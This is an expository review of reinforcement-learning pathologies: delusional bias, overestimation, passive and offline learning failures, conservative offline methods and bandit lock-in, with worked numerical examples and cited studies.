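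The failure also depends on how the agent explores. If it takes the action with the lower estimate only one time in ten, the same equations have two resting points. One has weights of about −1.06 and 0.40 and produces the policy worth 0.5, while the other has weights of about −0.23 and 0.30 and produces the policy worth 0.3. Which policy the agent learns then depends on its starting weights.

### What counts as delusional bias

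Delusional bias occurs when a backed-up value depends on a set of action choices that no single policy available to the agent can make. The Q-learning update uses the action with the highest estimate in the next state, without checking whether the agent could choose that action and still make the other choices its estimates depend on. An exploring agent can take action 2 in both state 2 and state 3 by chance, but it can't adopt a policy that chooses action 2 in both.

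The order of the training data can make the error much larger. Suppose the agent trains on all its data from state 4, then state 3, state 2 and state 1, and fits each batch exactly:

1. In state 4, action 2 earns 2, so w₁ becomes −2.
2. In state 3, the estimate for action 2 is already 2, which matches its backed-up value.
3. In state 2, the backed-up value of action 2 is also 2, so w₁ becomes 2.5.
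4. In state 1, the estimate for action 2 is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which again matches its backed-up value.

The agent now expects a total reward of 2 from action 2 in state 1. It moves to state 2 and then to state 3, where its estimate for action 2 is −2.5. It therefore takes action 1 and earns nothing. Repeating the batches in the same order leads back to the same weights.

In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, the estimates grow without limit. There are two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The agent has a single weight, w, and can only express policies that always stay in the current state or always switch. Up to a common scale, its estimate for staying in state 2 is 3w and its other estimates are about w. If w starts above zero, the agent's policy is to stay. But whenever it explores by switching from state 1 to state 2, the update moves its estimate for that switch toward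 nearly 3w, a value that depends on switching and then staying. With a discount of 0.99 and one exploratory action in ten, w keeps growing.

They also describe a "discounting paradox", in which an agent that ignores future reward does better in the long run than one that counts it in full. The agent makes two decisions but can only express policies that take the same action both times. Taking action 1 twice earns 1.9, action 2 twice earns 2, and action 1 followed by action 2 earns 2.1. Without discounting, Q-learning settles on action 1 because following it with action 2 would earn the most, but the agent has to repeat action 1 and earns 1.9. With a discount factor of zero, it settles on action 2 and earns 2.

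The conference reviewers disagreed about parts of this account in their comments, which appear in NIPS's *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018). One called the research potentially ground-breaking but saw no direct link between delusional bias and the discounting paradox, because the example compares a discounted problem with an undiscounted one. The same reviewer asked which classic examples of divergence are due to delusional bias. The two-state example shows only that delusional bias can cause divergence, so it doesn't answer this question.

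### Overestimation from noisy estimates

Delusional bias differs from the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy estimates. That overestimation shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth 0, and the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, and the update uses that highest estimate as the value of the state.

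If the agent averages 100 equally noisy samples for each action, the noise falls to a tenth and the expected maximum falls to 0.15. In the four-state problem, however, more data only brings the weights closer to the wrong fixed point.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates that learn from different experience. It uses one set to pick the action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the ten-action example, the noise that made an action look best in one set is absent from the other, so the estimate is 0 on average. But when the actions' true values differ, noise in the first set can lead the method to pick a worse action, which makes the estimate too low on average.

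Double Q-learning can overcorrect by a large amount. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) compared it with Q-learning on a small grid with random rewards, where the correct starting value was about 0.36. Q-learning's estimate was 14.43 too high and double Q-learning's was 7.22 too low. In CartPole, with neural networks and a correct value of about 181, Q-learning's estimate was 1,459 too high and double Q-learning's was 132 too low. On the grid, Q-learning with a small, constant step size of 0.05 was only about 0.1 too high. A smaller step size averages out noise, but it does not change where the weights settle in the four-state problem.

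Lu and colleagues tested double Q-learning on the discounting example, which contains no randomness. Double Q-learning settled on the same policies as ordinary Q-learning, both with and without discounting, so delusional bias needs a different remedy.

### Keeping the policies with the values

Lu and colleagues' remedy stores several values for each action. With each value, it stores the set of policies that would justify it, which they call an "information set". An update passes back every value from the next state, instead of only the maximum, and deletes those whose policies the agent cannot express.

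In the four-state problem, the calculation starts at the end of the row:

- In state 4, action 2 is worth 2 and action 1 is worth 0.
- In state 3, action 2 is worth 2 if the agent also takes action 2 in state 4, and 0 otherwise. Action 1 is worth 0.
- In state 2, action 2 would be worth 2 if the agent also took action 2 in states 3 and 4. No weights allow this, so the method deletes that value. Everything left is worth 0.
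- In state 1, action 2 is therefore worth 0. Action 1 is worth 0.5 if the agent takes action 2 in state 4, and 0.3 if it doesn't.

The highest value in state 1 is 0.5, and weights of −2 and 0.5 satisfy the conditions for that value. The method doesn't choose until it has followed each option back to the start, so it never commits to an action in state 3 that would rule out a better one elsewhere.

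Lu and colleagues prove that the values converge, that every policy the agent can express gets its correct value, and that the method returns the best of those policies. This holds when the rules of the environment are known and when the agent learns from samples, provided it samples enough and its step sizes shrink suitably. The theorem covers a version that keeps values in a table and uses the approximator only to decide which policies are possible. This version removes delusional bias, but the theorem does not cover the usual errors of fitting values with a network.

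The running time depends on how many policies the approximator can express. Lu and colleagues bound this number using the VC-dimension, which, for two actions, is the size of the largest set of states in which the agent can choose every possible combination of actions. For a weighted sum of features, the VC-dimension is at most the number of features. With 100 states and two actions, a weighted sum of two features can express at most 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible policies. With 20 features, the bound rises to about 7 × 10²⁰. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions only if the VC-dimension stays fixed.

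The method must also check repeatedly whether any weights can produce a given set of choices. For a weighted sum, this means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do efficiently, but for neural networks the check is NP-hard. One reviewer objected that assuming a procedure for this check avoids part of the problem, and that the method is hardest to use on large tasks, where agents most need approximation.

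More recent theory suggests that other algorithms face the same difficulty. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, prove that finding a nearly best policy among those that a set of features can express is NP-hard in the number of features. This holds even if the agent can query a simulator for any state and action, and another set of features represents the value of every such policy exactly. The result is consistent with the 2018 guarantee because the number of states in their hard problems grows exponentially with a power of the number of features.

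Lu and colleagues tested the new method on small four-by-four and five-by-five grids with randomly generated features and a reward of 10 in the far corner. Standard methods learned policies worth zero in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible value. Part of this gap may exist because the new method stored its values in a table, while the standard methods had to fit theirs with only four or five features.

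### ConQUR on Atari games

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exact check with a penalty that a neural network can train on. Each backed-up value assumes that a certain action is the best one in the next state. If the network later estimates a higher value for another action in that state, the penalty grows with the difference. This makes incompatible choices less likely but doesn't rule them out. The full method also trains several versions of the network on different assumed actions and keeps the most promising ones, instead of keeping the complete list of information sets.

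The researchers first added only the penalty to the Deep Q-Network and to its double Q-learning version, and tested both on 19 Atari games. With one penalty strength for all games, each penalised version improved on its original in 11 games. Choosing the best strength for each game raised this to 16 and 17 respectively, but tuning this way favours the new method. Adding the penalty to the Deep Q-Network helped more than switching to double Q-learning in 15 games, which fits the view that the two methods address different errors.

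For the full method, Su and colleagues took networks already trained on 200 million frames of each of 59 games, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on 4 million more frames. Scores rose by 189% on average over the original networks. This average depends heavily on a few games. Venture's score rose 35-fold and Elevator Action's 23-fold, and if the figure is a plain average over games, those two account for about half of it.

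A fairer baseline also trained 16 versions of the final layer from the same starting point, but without the penalty. Against this baseline, ConQUR's advantage was much smaller:

| Change in score relative to the baseline | Games |
|---|---|
| Up at least 10% | 16 |
| Up 1–10% | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| Down more than 1% | 8 |

Su and colleagues regard the gains as direct evidence of delusional bias in the original networks, because the frozen layers rule out better features as an explanation. But the penalty also makes the network's choices steadier, which could improve learning even where the assumed actions were compatible. The comparison is stronger evidence for a modest benefit from the penalty than for any estimate of how common delusional bias is.

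### Whether larger networks remove the problem

Lu and colleagues claim that more expressive approximators do not resolve delusional bias. Any network of fixed size has a finite VC-dimension, d. With two actions, any set of d + 1 states has some combination of actions that the network can't produce. A larger network can have a higher d, but d is still finite.

This proves that incompatible choices exist in any environment with enough states, but not that they affect learning, because the missing combination may not be part of any good policy. In the four-state problem, a third feature that is 1 for action 2 in state 3 and 0 everywhere else would let the agent take action 2 in every state. More capacity can therefore remove a particular conflict, but it can't rule out conflicts in general.

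In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) tested the effect of capacity directly and showed that similar failures can occur without bootstrapping. In their hardest example, the agent starts in state A and goes either left through B and D or right through C and E. The true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is better. But the approximator stores one number for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

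If the agent goes right, it learns that E is worth 3, so B also appears to be worth 3 and going left looks better. If it goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1, so C also appears to be worth −1 and going left still looks better. The agent therefore always ends up going left, even if it learns from final outcomes. Its estimates are exact for the states it visits and wrong only for the action it no longer tries.

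Young and Sutton then trained small neural networks on versions of this problem. With four hidden units, the agent learned to go right, but very slowly. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs settled on estimates that favoured left, and in the other seven the agent kept switching between left and right.

Young and Sutton doubt that capacity is a serious constraint in many standard tests. An Atari game typically occupies 2–4 kilobytes, while an agent's network may occupy more than 4,000 kilobytes. The comparison is only suggestive, since a small program can generate a vast number of screens. It is still a reason for caution about ConQUR's full results, because ConQUR retrains only the final layer, which leaves far less capacity than training the whole network. Young and Sutton expect the problem to matter more as agents face environments much larger than their networks can represent.

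Methods that adjust the policy directly are another way to avoid the problem. Young and Sutton point out that if an agent estimates from complete episodes how a change in its policy would affect total reward, the best policy it can express is always a resting point for learning. These estimates are noisy, however. *PC-PG* (2020) combines this approach with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and actions. Its guarantee compares the learned policy with any chosen policy and allows for errors in fitting the values, averaged over the states the chosen policy visits. The paper includes examples in which most earlier methods fail because of delusional bias.

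Researchers are still studying even the simplest cases of Q-learning with features. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that has two actions and a single non-negative feature, and can express only two policies. Learning is stable in only one of the cases considered if the agent ignores its current estimates when exploring, for instance by tossing a coin, but it is stable in all of them if the agent favours actions with higher estimates in a suitable way.

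## Two identical learners, one of which never acts

An agent's estimates affect which actions it tries, and the results of those actions become its training data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) broke this loop by training two agents of the same design on the same data while letting only one choose the actions. The other agent usually played much worse.

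### The tandem experiment

The researchers took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

In the tandem experiment, both agents use the double Q-learning version of the Deep Q-Network. Their networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights. The active agent plays an Atari game for 200 million steps, and both agents train on the same batches of its stored experience in the same order. The passive agent plays only in periodic tests, and neither agent trains on the experience from those tests.

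Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. The same effect appeared in simpler control tasks and with R2D2, a more elaborate agent.

After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. This figure does not measure the harm directly, because two agents choosing at random among four actions would disagree just as often, and in some games many choices have no lasting consequences. The networks usually gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for the other actions agreed less. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

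### How the error survives

Suppose a corridor leads to a room with three doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 1, doors 2 and 3 give nothing, and every door ends the episode. Both networks value door 1 correctly, but because of their random starting weights, the active network wrongly values door 2 at 1.5 and the passive network wrongly values door 3 at 1.5.

The active agent opens door 2 and gets nothing. Both networks train on this result and lower their estimates for door 2. The active agent then settles on door 1 and rarely opens door 3, so the passive network gets little evidence to correct its own error.

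The error also spreads to the corridor. With a discount of 0.9, the correct value of walking into the room is 0.9, but the passive network's backed-up value is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The data may contain this walk thousands of times, and every copy moves the network's estimate towards 1.35. In a test, the passive agent walks in, opens door 3 and gets nothing, but it never trains on that result.

If the active agent stored its values in a table, a little random exploration would correct its estimate for door 3. Picking a door at random 3% of the time, it would open door 3 on about 1% of its visits, or about ten times in 1,000 visits. With a step size of 0.5, those ten attempts would bring the estimate down from 1.5 to about 0.001. In a neural network, however, training on the other 990 visits can push the estimate back up.

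In the example, the passive agent could have failed for three reasons: bootstrapping, too little data about some actions, or a network that generalises wrongly. Ostrovski and colleagues changed each in turn.

### Removing the bootstrapping

The researchers first gave the passive network the active network's backed-up values. In the example, this would correct the value of the corridor, because the active network no longer overestimates any door. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly. It still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong.

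Bootstrapping therefore makes the overestimates larger but is not the main cause of the poor play. An agent can choose badly even when its errors are small. For example, if it values door 1 at 1 and door 3 at 1.05, it opens door 3 even if door 1 is better.

A stricter test removed bootstrapping. The researchers trained an agent normally, copied it, and kept using the original to generate data. They trained the copy to predict the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded actions became accurate, but its play collapsed. The copy chose actions by comparing its estimates for all the available actions, and it had little data to correct its estimates for actions the original rarely took.

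The researchers repeated the test with fresh random weights, which addresses the possible objection that the original's weights were a poor starting point for this prediction task. The new network also learned to predict the recorded results but never played better than chance.

### Changing the data

If missing evidence is the problem, data that cover more actions should help. The researchers tried several changes to the tandem experiment.

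| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent explores at random more often | It came closer to the active agent's score |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | No substantial change |
| The passive agent trains from a larger replay buffer | It fell behind more slowly, but still fell well behind |
| 10–20% of its training data come from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
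| 50% of its training data come from its own play | The gap disappeared |

Comparing the first two rows shows that randomness alone is not enough. Random exploration gives the active agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid, but repeating its previous action mostly does not.

The passive agent's own play is especially useful because the agent chooses the actions it overestimates, and so tests those estimates without needing to know which are wrong. Only about 1% of the active agent's visits to the room test door 3. If a tenth of the data came from the passive agent, which explores at the same rate, about 11% of the visits would test door 3 until the passive agent's estimate for that door fell.

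The researchers also used copies of trained agents to check whether the different starting weights caused the gap. Each copy began with the same weights as the original and trained on data from the original's fixed policy. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly. When the copy trained on the original's last replay buffer instead, its performance fell more slowly. That buffer held experience from many versions of the original's policy, so it probably covered more actions.

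The failure can therefore occur even when both learners start with the same weights. Further training on data from a single policy can create errors that the copy did not have at the start.

### The network's part

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training does not fully explain its errors. Changing the optimiser, the method that adjusts the network's weights, did not affect the gap between the two agents.

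The researchers next trained the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The passive network could therefore represent much better estimates than the ones it learned from the usual data.

In another test, the two agents shared the lower layers of a five-layer network, and only the active agent's training changed those layers. The passive agent did better the more layers they shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only its final layer. This suggests that sharing the active agent's representation leaves the passive network less freedom to generalise wrongly.

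The results on network size are harder to use because the paper's main text reports that wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it, while an appendix describes the opposite pattern.

Together, these tests give strong evidence that the failure comes from combining a flexible network with data that rarely include some actions. The passive agent's errors are therefore delusions. Ostrovski and colleagues also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, unless something else restrains it. Their evidence for this is limited. When they replaced the passive agent's learning method with QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of possible returns, the passive agent matched the active one in one of four games and beat it in another. In the other two, it did worse than the original passive agent or became unstable.

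### A repeat with learned models

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 31 robot and game tasks with DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. One passive agent received the active agent's training batches in their original order. Another could use the active agent's whole record from the start. Both generally did worse than the active agent, although the one with the whole record sometimes learned faster at first.

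In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The researchers counted how often the places on each agent's final route appeared in the training data. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 37 for the passive agent that received the original batches, and 54.5 for the passive agent that had the whole record. The passive agents had followed their policies into places where their models had little data.

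A poor model explained only part of the passive agent's worse performance. A passive agent that used the active agent's model throughout training still performed slightly worse than the active agent in some tasks and much worse in others.

Adding 10% of the passive agent's own experience was enough to restore its performance. Chen and colleagues also tried collecting new experience only when the model's errors on the agent's current route were well above its errors on the stored data. This needed an average of only 5.67% new data. That figure understates how much the agent acts, because it excludes the regular test episodes that the method uses to decide when to collect more.

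Data from good play alone made the problem worse because they covered fewer states. Data gathered only to explore helped in many tasks but contained too little useful experience for some of the hardest ones. The best data for a passive learner therefore include both successful play and departures from it.

### Extrapolation error

The tandem experiment extends an earlier test by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They studied offline learning from a fixed record, which is attractive for robotics and medicine because trying out a poor policy in those fields can be expensive or dangerous.

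Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as joint movements, on three kinds of data from a simulated hopping robot:

- a million steps from an agent that explored heavily as it learned;
- the data of another agent while both agents trained at the same time, as in the tandem experiment;
- a million steps from an expert.

In all three tests, the agent did much worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Even with expert data, it soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value.

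Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem extrapolation error. It arises when an update uses the value of an action that rarely or never appears in the record. The network has to estimate that value from other data, and the maximum in the update tends to select estimates that are too high. As with door 3, an offline agent never gets the evidence to correct them.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to consider only actions like those in the record. In the room, if the record contains no attempt at door 3, the agent ignores that door when it looks for the highest value. For deterministic environments with finitely many states, they prove that a table-based version learns the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The theorem also requires that every recorded move either ends the episode or leads to a state from which the record contains an action.

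The neural-network version, BCQ, trains a generator to propose actions similar to the recorded ones, then picks the proposed action with the highest estimated value. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all three tests and in a fourth with noisy demonstrations. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later reported that a version of BCQ did best among the offline methods compared on Atari, where the existing methods had performed worse than the policy that collected the data.

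### Conservative value estimates

Another approach keeps every action available but lowers the estimates for actions that the record does not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a widely used version, known as CQL. For each recorded state s and action a, it adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

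The sum runs over every available action b, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate when one action's estimate is well above the rest, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one.

Suppose a fixed record contains only door 1, and the agent values the three doors at 1, 0 and 1.5. The penalty is α × (2.10 − 1) = 1.10α. If the estimate for door 3 falls to −1.5, the penalty drops to 0.37α. The agent then opens door 1, and the backed-up value for the corridor returns to the correct 0.9.

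Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of a policy in the recorded states is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This bound applies to the policy's average over its actions, so the estimate for a single action may still be too high. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the record includes every action in each of those states, which is not true of the room.

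In the experiments, agents often failed without the penalty and succeeded with it. The researchers compared CQL with SAC, which lacks this penalty, and with an agent that only imitated the recorded actions. On the scale below, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

| Simulated robot and source of data | SAC | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert policy | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
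| HalfCheetah, moderately good policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d, random and expert policies | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Hopper, random policy | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

SAC came close to CQL on the random data. This would be expected if missing actions were the main problem, because a random policy tries a wide range of actions. CQL had its largest advantage over both alternatives on the mixed data, where an agent has to tell good recorded actions from bad ones and also avoid unrecorded ones.

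The Atari results also fit this explanation. Trained on 1% of another agent's experience, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, while the better of two unpenalised methods scored 384. With 10%, CQL scored 13,856 and the better unpenalised method scored 8,624, and an unpenalised method did best in two of the five games tested.

### How well caution works now

The standard approach is now to lower uncertain estimates or stay close to the recorded actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conservatism the field's dominant design principle. *SMAC* (2026) groups most methods by whether they train the policy to resemble the data, keep the policy's own choices out of the backed-up values, or lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

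These methods can prevent the collapse seen with unpenalised learners, but none does so reliably on every dataset. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, retested ten methods on nine datasets and found no consistent winner. ReBRAC, which rewards the policy for staying close to recorded actions, ranked first on five datasets for at least one amount of tuning. IQL, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those it estimates are better, did the same on four. The researchers left CQL out of their own combined algorithm because they judged its performance too weak to justify its complexity.

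Three other methods that train on simulated steps did worse. Outside the walking and running tasks on which researchers first tested them, none ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation.

Jackson and colleagues also found that many earlier results depended on extensive testing in the real environment, and that the amount of testing was often not reported. A researcher might train several policies with different penalty strengths, test them all, and publish the best score. Each agent still learns from a fixed record, but the researcher can see from the tests which agents have harmful errors. Offline learning is supposed to work without such feedback, even in this limited form, so the published scores can overstate how well a method works when nobody can test its policy first.

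### The cost for good actions

A conservative method lowers the estimated value of an untried action without testing the action. In the room, lowering door 3's estimate from 1.5 to −1.5 replaces one false belief with another, since the true value is 0. The new error is harmless because the agent is right to avoid the door. But if door 3 gave a reward of 2, the same record would produce the same low estimate, and the agent would miss the best option.

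CQL's penalty can keep lowering the estimate for door 3 without limit as training continues, because nothing in the record pulls it back up. *RankQ* (2026) identifies this as a problem for agents that resume learning from their own experience, and also criticises CQL for preferring recorded actions uniformly over all others. This preference is especially harmful when the recorded actions are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that CQL's performance on two robot tasks fell as the proportion of random to expert data increased.

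Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, isolated the drawback of conservatism in a problem with two slot machines. The record covers only machine A, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. The researchers trained several models on it, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for machine B as for machine A. A conservative agent subtracts a penalty proportional to how much the predictions differ.

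Suppose the models' average estimate for B is 0.7 and their disagreement is 0.3, compared with 0.5 and 0.03 for A. With a penalty strength of 1, the agent scores B at 0.40 and A at 0.47, so it chooses A. With a strength of 0.5, it would choose B. Nothing in the record shows which strength is right, because that depends on how often B actually gives a reward. If B does so 90% of the time, an agent that always chooses A earns about 50 rewards over 100 plays, while always choosing B would earn about 90.

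*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) addresses this trade-off with a gentler penalty and reports better results than strong existing methods. Ni and colleagues instead removed the penalty. Their agent trains across many models that fit the record but differ on what the record leaves out, and it remembers what has happened since the start of the episode. Once deployed, it can try machine B a few times and then choose the machine that pays better. It loses a little by trying B when B is worse, and gains a lot when B is much better.

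Without a penalty, the agent needs another defence against overestimated values. Ni and colleagues simulate 64 to 512 steps with their models before using a value estimate, and stop earlier if the models disagree too much. With a discount of 0.99, an error in the final estimate shrinks to about 53% of its size after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. Versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values.

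Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading conservative methods and achieved the best published results on seven of them. Among the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of actions. In the low-quality data, the best action is more likely to be one the agent has never seen.

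## Giving up on the better option after a bad start

Unlike an offline agent, an agent that acts for itself can try an option it undervalues, but it never will if its estimate of that option is low enough. The false belief then persists because the agent avoids the only experience that could correct it.

### One unlucky try

The simplest case is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which the agent chooses among options but doesn't move between states. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 half the time and option B gives a reward of 1 four times in five. The agent tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, tossing a coin if they tie.

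| First try of A | First try of B | Chance | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Fails | 10% | Chooses A for good |
| Fails | Pays | 40% | Chooses B for good |
| Fails | Fails | 10% | Settles on whichever option pays first |
| Pays | Pays | 40% | Switches between them for a while and may settle on either |

If A succeeds and B fails at first, their averages are 1 and 0. Later failures pull A's average down towards 0.5, but its first success keeps it above 0, so the agent never tries B again and B's average stays at 0. At least 10% of runs therefore end on A, the worse option. When both options fail at first, A is the first to succeed in about 38% of those runs, which brings the total to nearly 14% before counting any runs in which both succeeded at first.

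The agent's estimate for A becomes very accurate, while its estimate for B stays at 0 instead of 0.8. Over 1,000 further tries, the agent gets about 300 fewer rewards because of this mistake. The estimate for B is a delusion because further training never changes it.

Trying each option several times first is a weaker safeguard than it seems. With five tries each, the chance that B always fails and A succeeds at least once drops to about 0.03%, but the agent will also give up on B if B's average falls below some level and A's average then stays above it. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied customers who each read all earlier reviews and then choose one of two products, which amounts to a single agent that never explores. They proved that the chance of settling on the worse product is far larger than the all-failures calculation implies, and that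 it does not shrink exponentially as the number of first tries grows.

Short bursts of exploration don't remove the problem either. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each customer make several choices in a row, so an early experiment can improve that customer's later choices. Each purchase carries a small cost. In their main model, with two products that either satisfy or don't, the customers still abandon the better product with positive probability, however many choices each one makes.

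*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes a "decoy", an option that looks best under a false account of the rewards. The paper shows how, when an agent draws conclusions about one option from another, misleading early results can make it adopt that account and choose the decoy for good. The false account is right about the decoy's rewards, so choosing the decoy never exposes the mistake.

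However, agents that never explore do well in some problems. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that they outperformed leading exploration methods when there were very many options. An agent that drops a disappointing option in such a problem has plenty of others to try, and if many of them are nearly as good as the best, it loses little reward by settling on one of those.

### The hot stove effect

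If an agent underrates an option, it avoids that option and the error persists, whereas it discovers that it has overrated an option by choosing it again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the example of someone who burns a hand on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. They offered it as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

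The effect can occur even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who twice samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the learner takes ten more samples. Otherwise, the learner takes only one more.

If a learner's first average is 1, it takes ten more samples, which average 0 in expectation, so its final average is about 2/12, or 0.17. If its first average is −1, it takes only one more sample, and its final average is about −2/3. High and low first averages are equally likely, but later samples correct the low ones less. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below the true value of 0.

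Denrell proves that this bias appears for any distribution of payoffs if a higher first average always leads to more samples. Learners who correctly allow for the size of their sample are right on average, but in the standard case with normal distributions, most of them still underestimate the option. The bias disappears as samples accumulate, so the error is a delusion only when the agent stops trying the option. An agent that just tries it less often is still learning.

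The reverse happened in the tandem experiment, where overestimates survived because the passive agent could not test them. Aminmansour and colleagues use the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect to explain why a learned model keeps some of its errors.

### A small reward in front of a large one

When reward is sparse, an agent can give up on the better option even without bad luck. Suppose it has to choose correctly between two moves 20 times in a row to reach the goal, and any wrong move ends the attempt without reward. If it chooses at random, it reaches the goal on average once in every 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts. After 100,000 attempts, it has only a 9% chance of having reached the goal even once.

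Now suppose that a wrong first move leads to a side exit with a reward of 0.1. The goal's reward is 1, so with a discount of 0.99, heading for it is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The agent soon learns that the side exit gives 0.1, while its estimate for the other move stays at 0. If it picks a random action 10% of the time, it now makes the correct first move in only 5% of attempts instead of 50%. It still has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 19 moves right, so it finds the goal about once in ten million attempts, a tenth as often as it would without the side exit's reward.

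The estimate of 0 is almost exactly right for the agent's current behaviour, because an agent that chooses its later moves by coin toss can expect a return of about 0.0000016 from the first move. The estimate is false only as the move's value under the best policy, which is what Q-learning is supposed to learn. The agent's ordinary experience does not contradict it.

The position of the small reward matters as much as its size. If the agent earned 0.1 for the fifth correct move instead, it would learn the first five moves but would have to make the remaining 15 by chance. With the same exploration rate, it would find the goal about once in 42,000 attempts.

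### Exploration rates and optimistic starting values

A direct test of this explanation is to vary how often the agent explores. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, did this with table-based Q-learning on small grids with obstacles, where each step has the same cost. They ran each setting 100 times and compared the learned values with exact ones. On one of the harder grids, the results were as follows:

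| Share of exploratory actions | Runs in which every state's value became correct | Average time until the start state's value was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.17 s |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.20 s |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 s |
| 0.75 | 76% | 0.35 s |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.49 s |
| 1 | 100% | 1.28 s |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent learned the correct value of every state, including states far from any sensible route to the goal. They do not measure how often the agent reached the goal. The agent that never explored got some values wrong in every run, but it learned the correct value of the start state fastest.

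This agent avoided lock-in because of its starting values. All its estimates began equal, and each step added a penalty, so an action looked worse once the agent had tried it. The untried actions then looked better, so the agent worked through them without any random choices. Researchers call this optimistic starting values.

The remaining errors did no harm while every move had a fixed result. Georgiev and colleagues then made one move in a thousand go astray at random. The agent that never explored still learned the correct value of the start state, but its journeys took anywhere from 64 to 27,731 steps. No agent with an exploration rate of 0.25 or more needed over 67 steps. A stray move can push an agent into a region it knows little about, where its false beliefs affect which moves it chooses.

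When one move in a hundred went astray, no exploration rate produced correct values everywhere on this grid, even with several times as many episodes. The researchers found that noisier outcomes require a smaller step size, so exploration removes only one source of error here.

The two-option problem also isolates the effect of optimism. Suppose the agent starts as if each option had already paid three times out of three. If A then pays and B fails, their averages are 1 and 0.75. The agent chooses A until A's average falls below 0.75, then goes back to B. The agent abandons B for good only if B's average falls below 0.5, which requires B's failures to outnumber its real successes by four at some point. The chance of that is (0.2/0.8)⁴, or about 0.4%. The agent still never explores deliberately, but changing only its starting belief has reduced the risk of lock-in from at least 10% to at most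 0.4%.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the chance of failure can fall exponentially as optimism increases, but that no fixed amount of optimism brings it to zero. Pessimism does no better than taking the plain average. But if even a small fraction of the customers are optimists, everyone benefits, because the optimists keep testing the neglected product and the others read their reviews.

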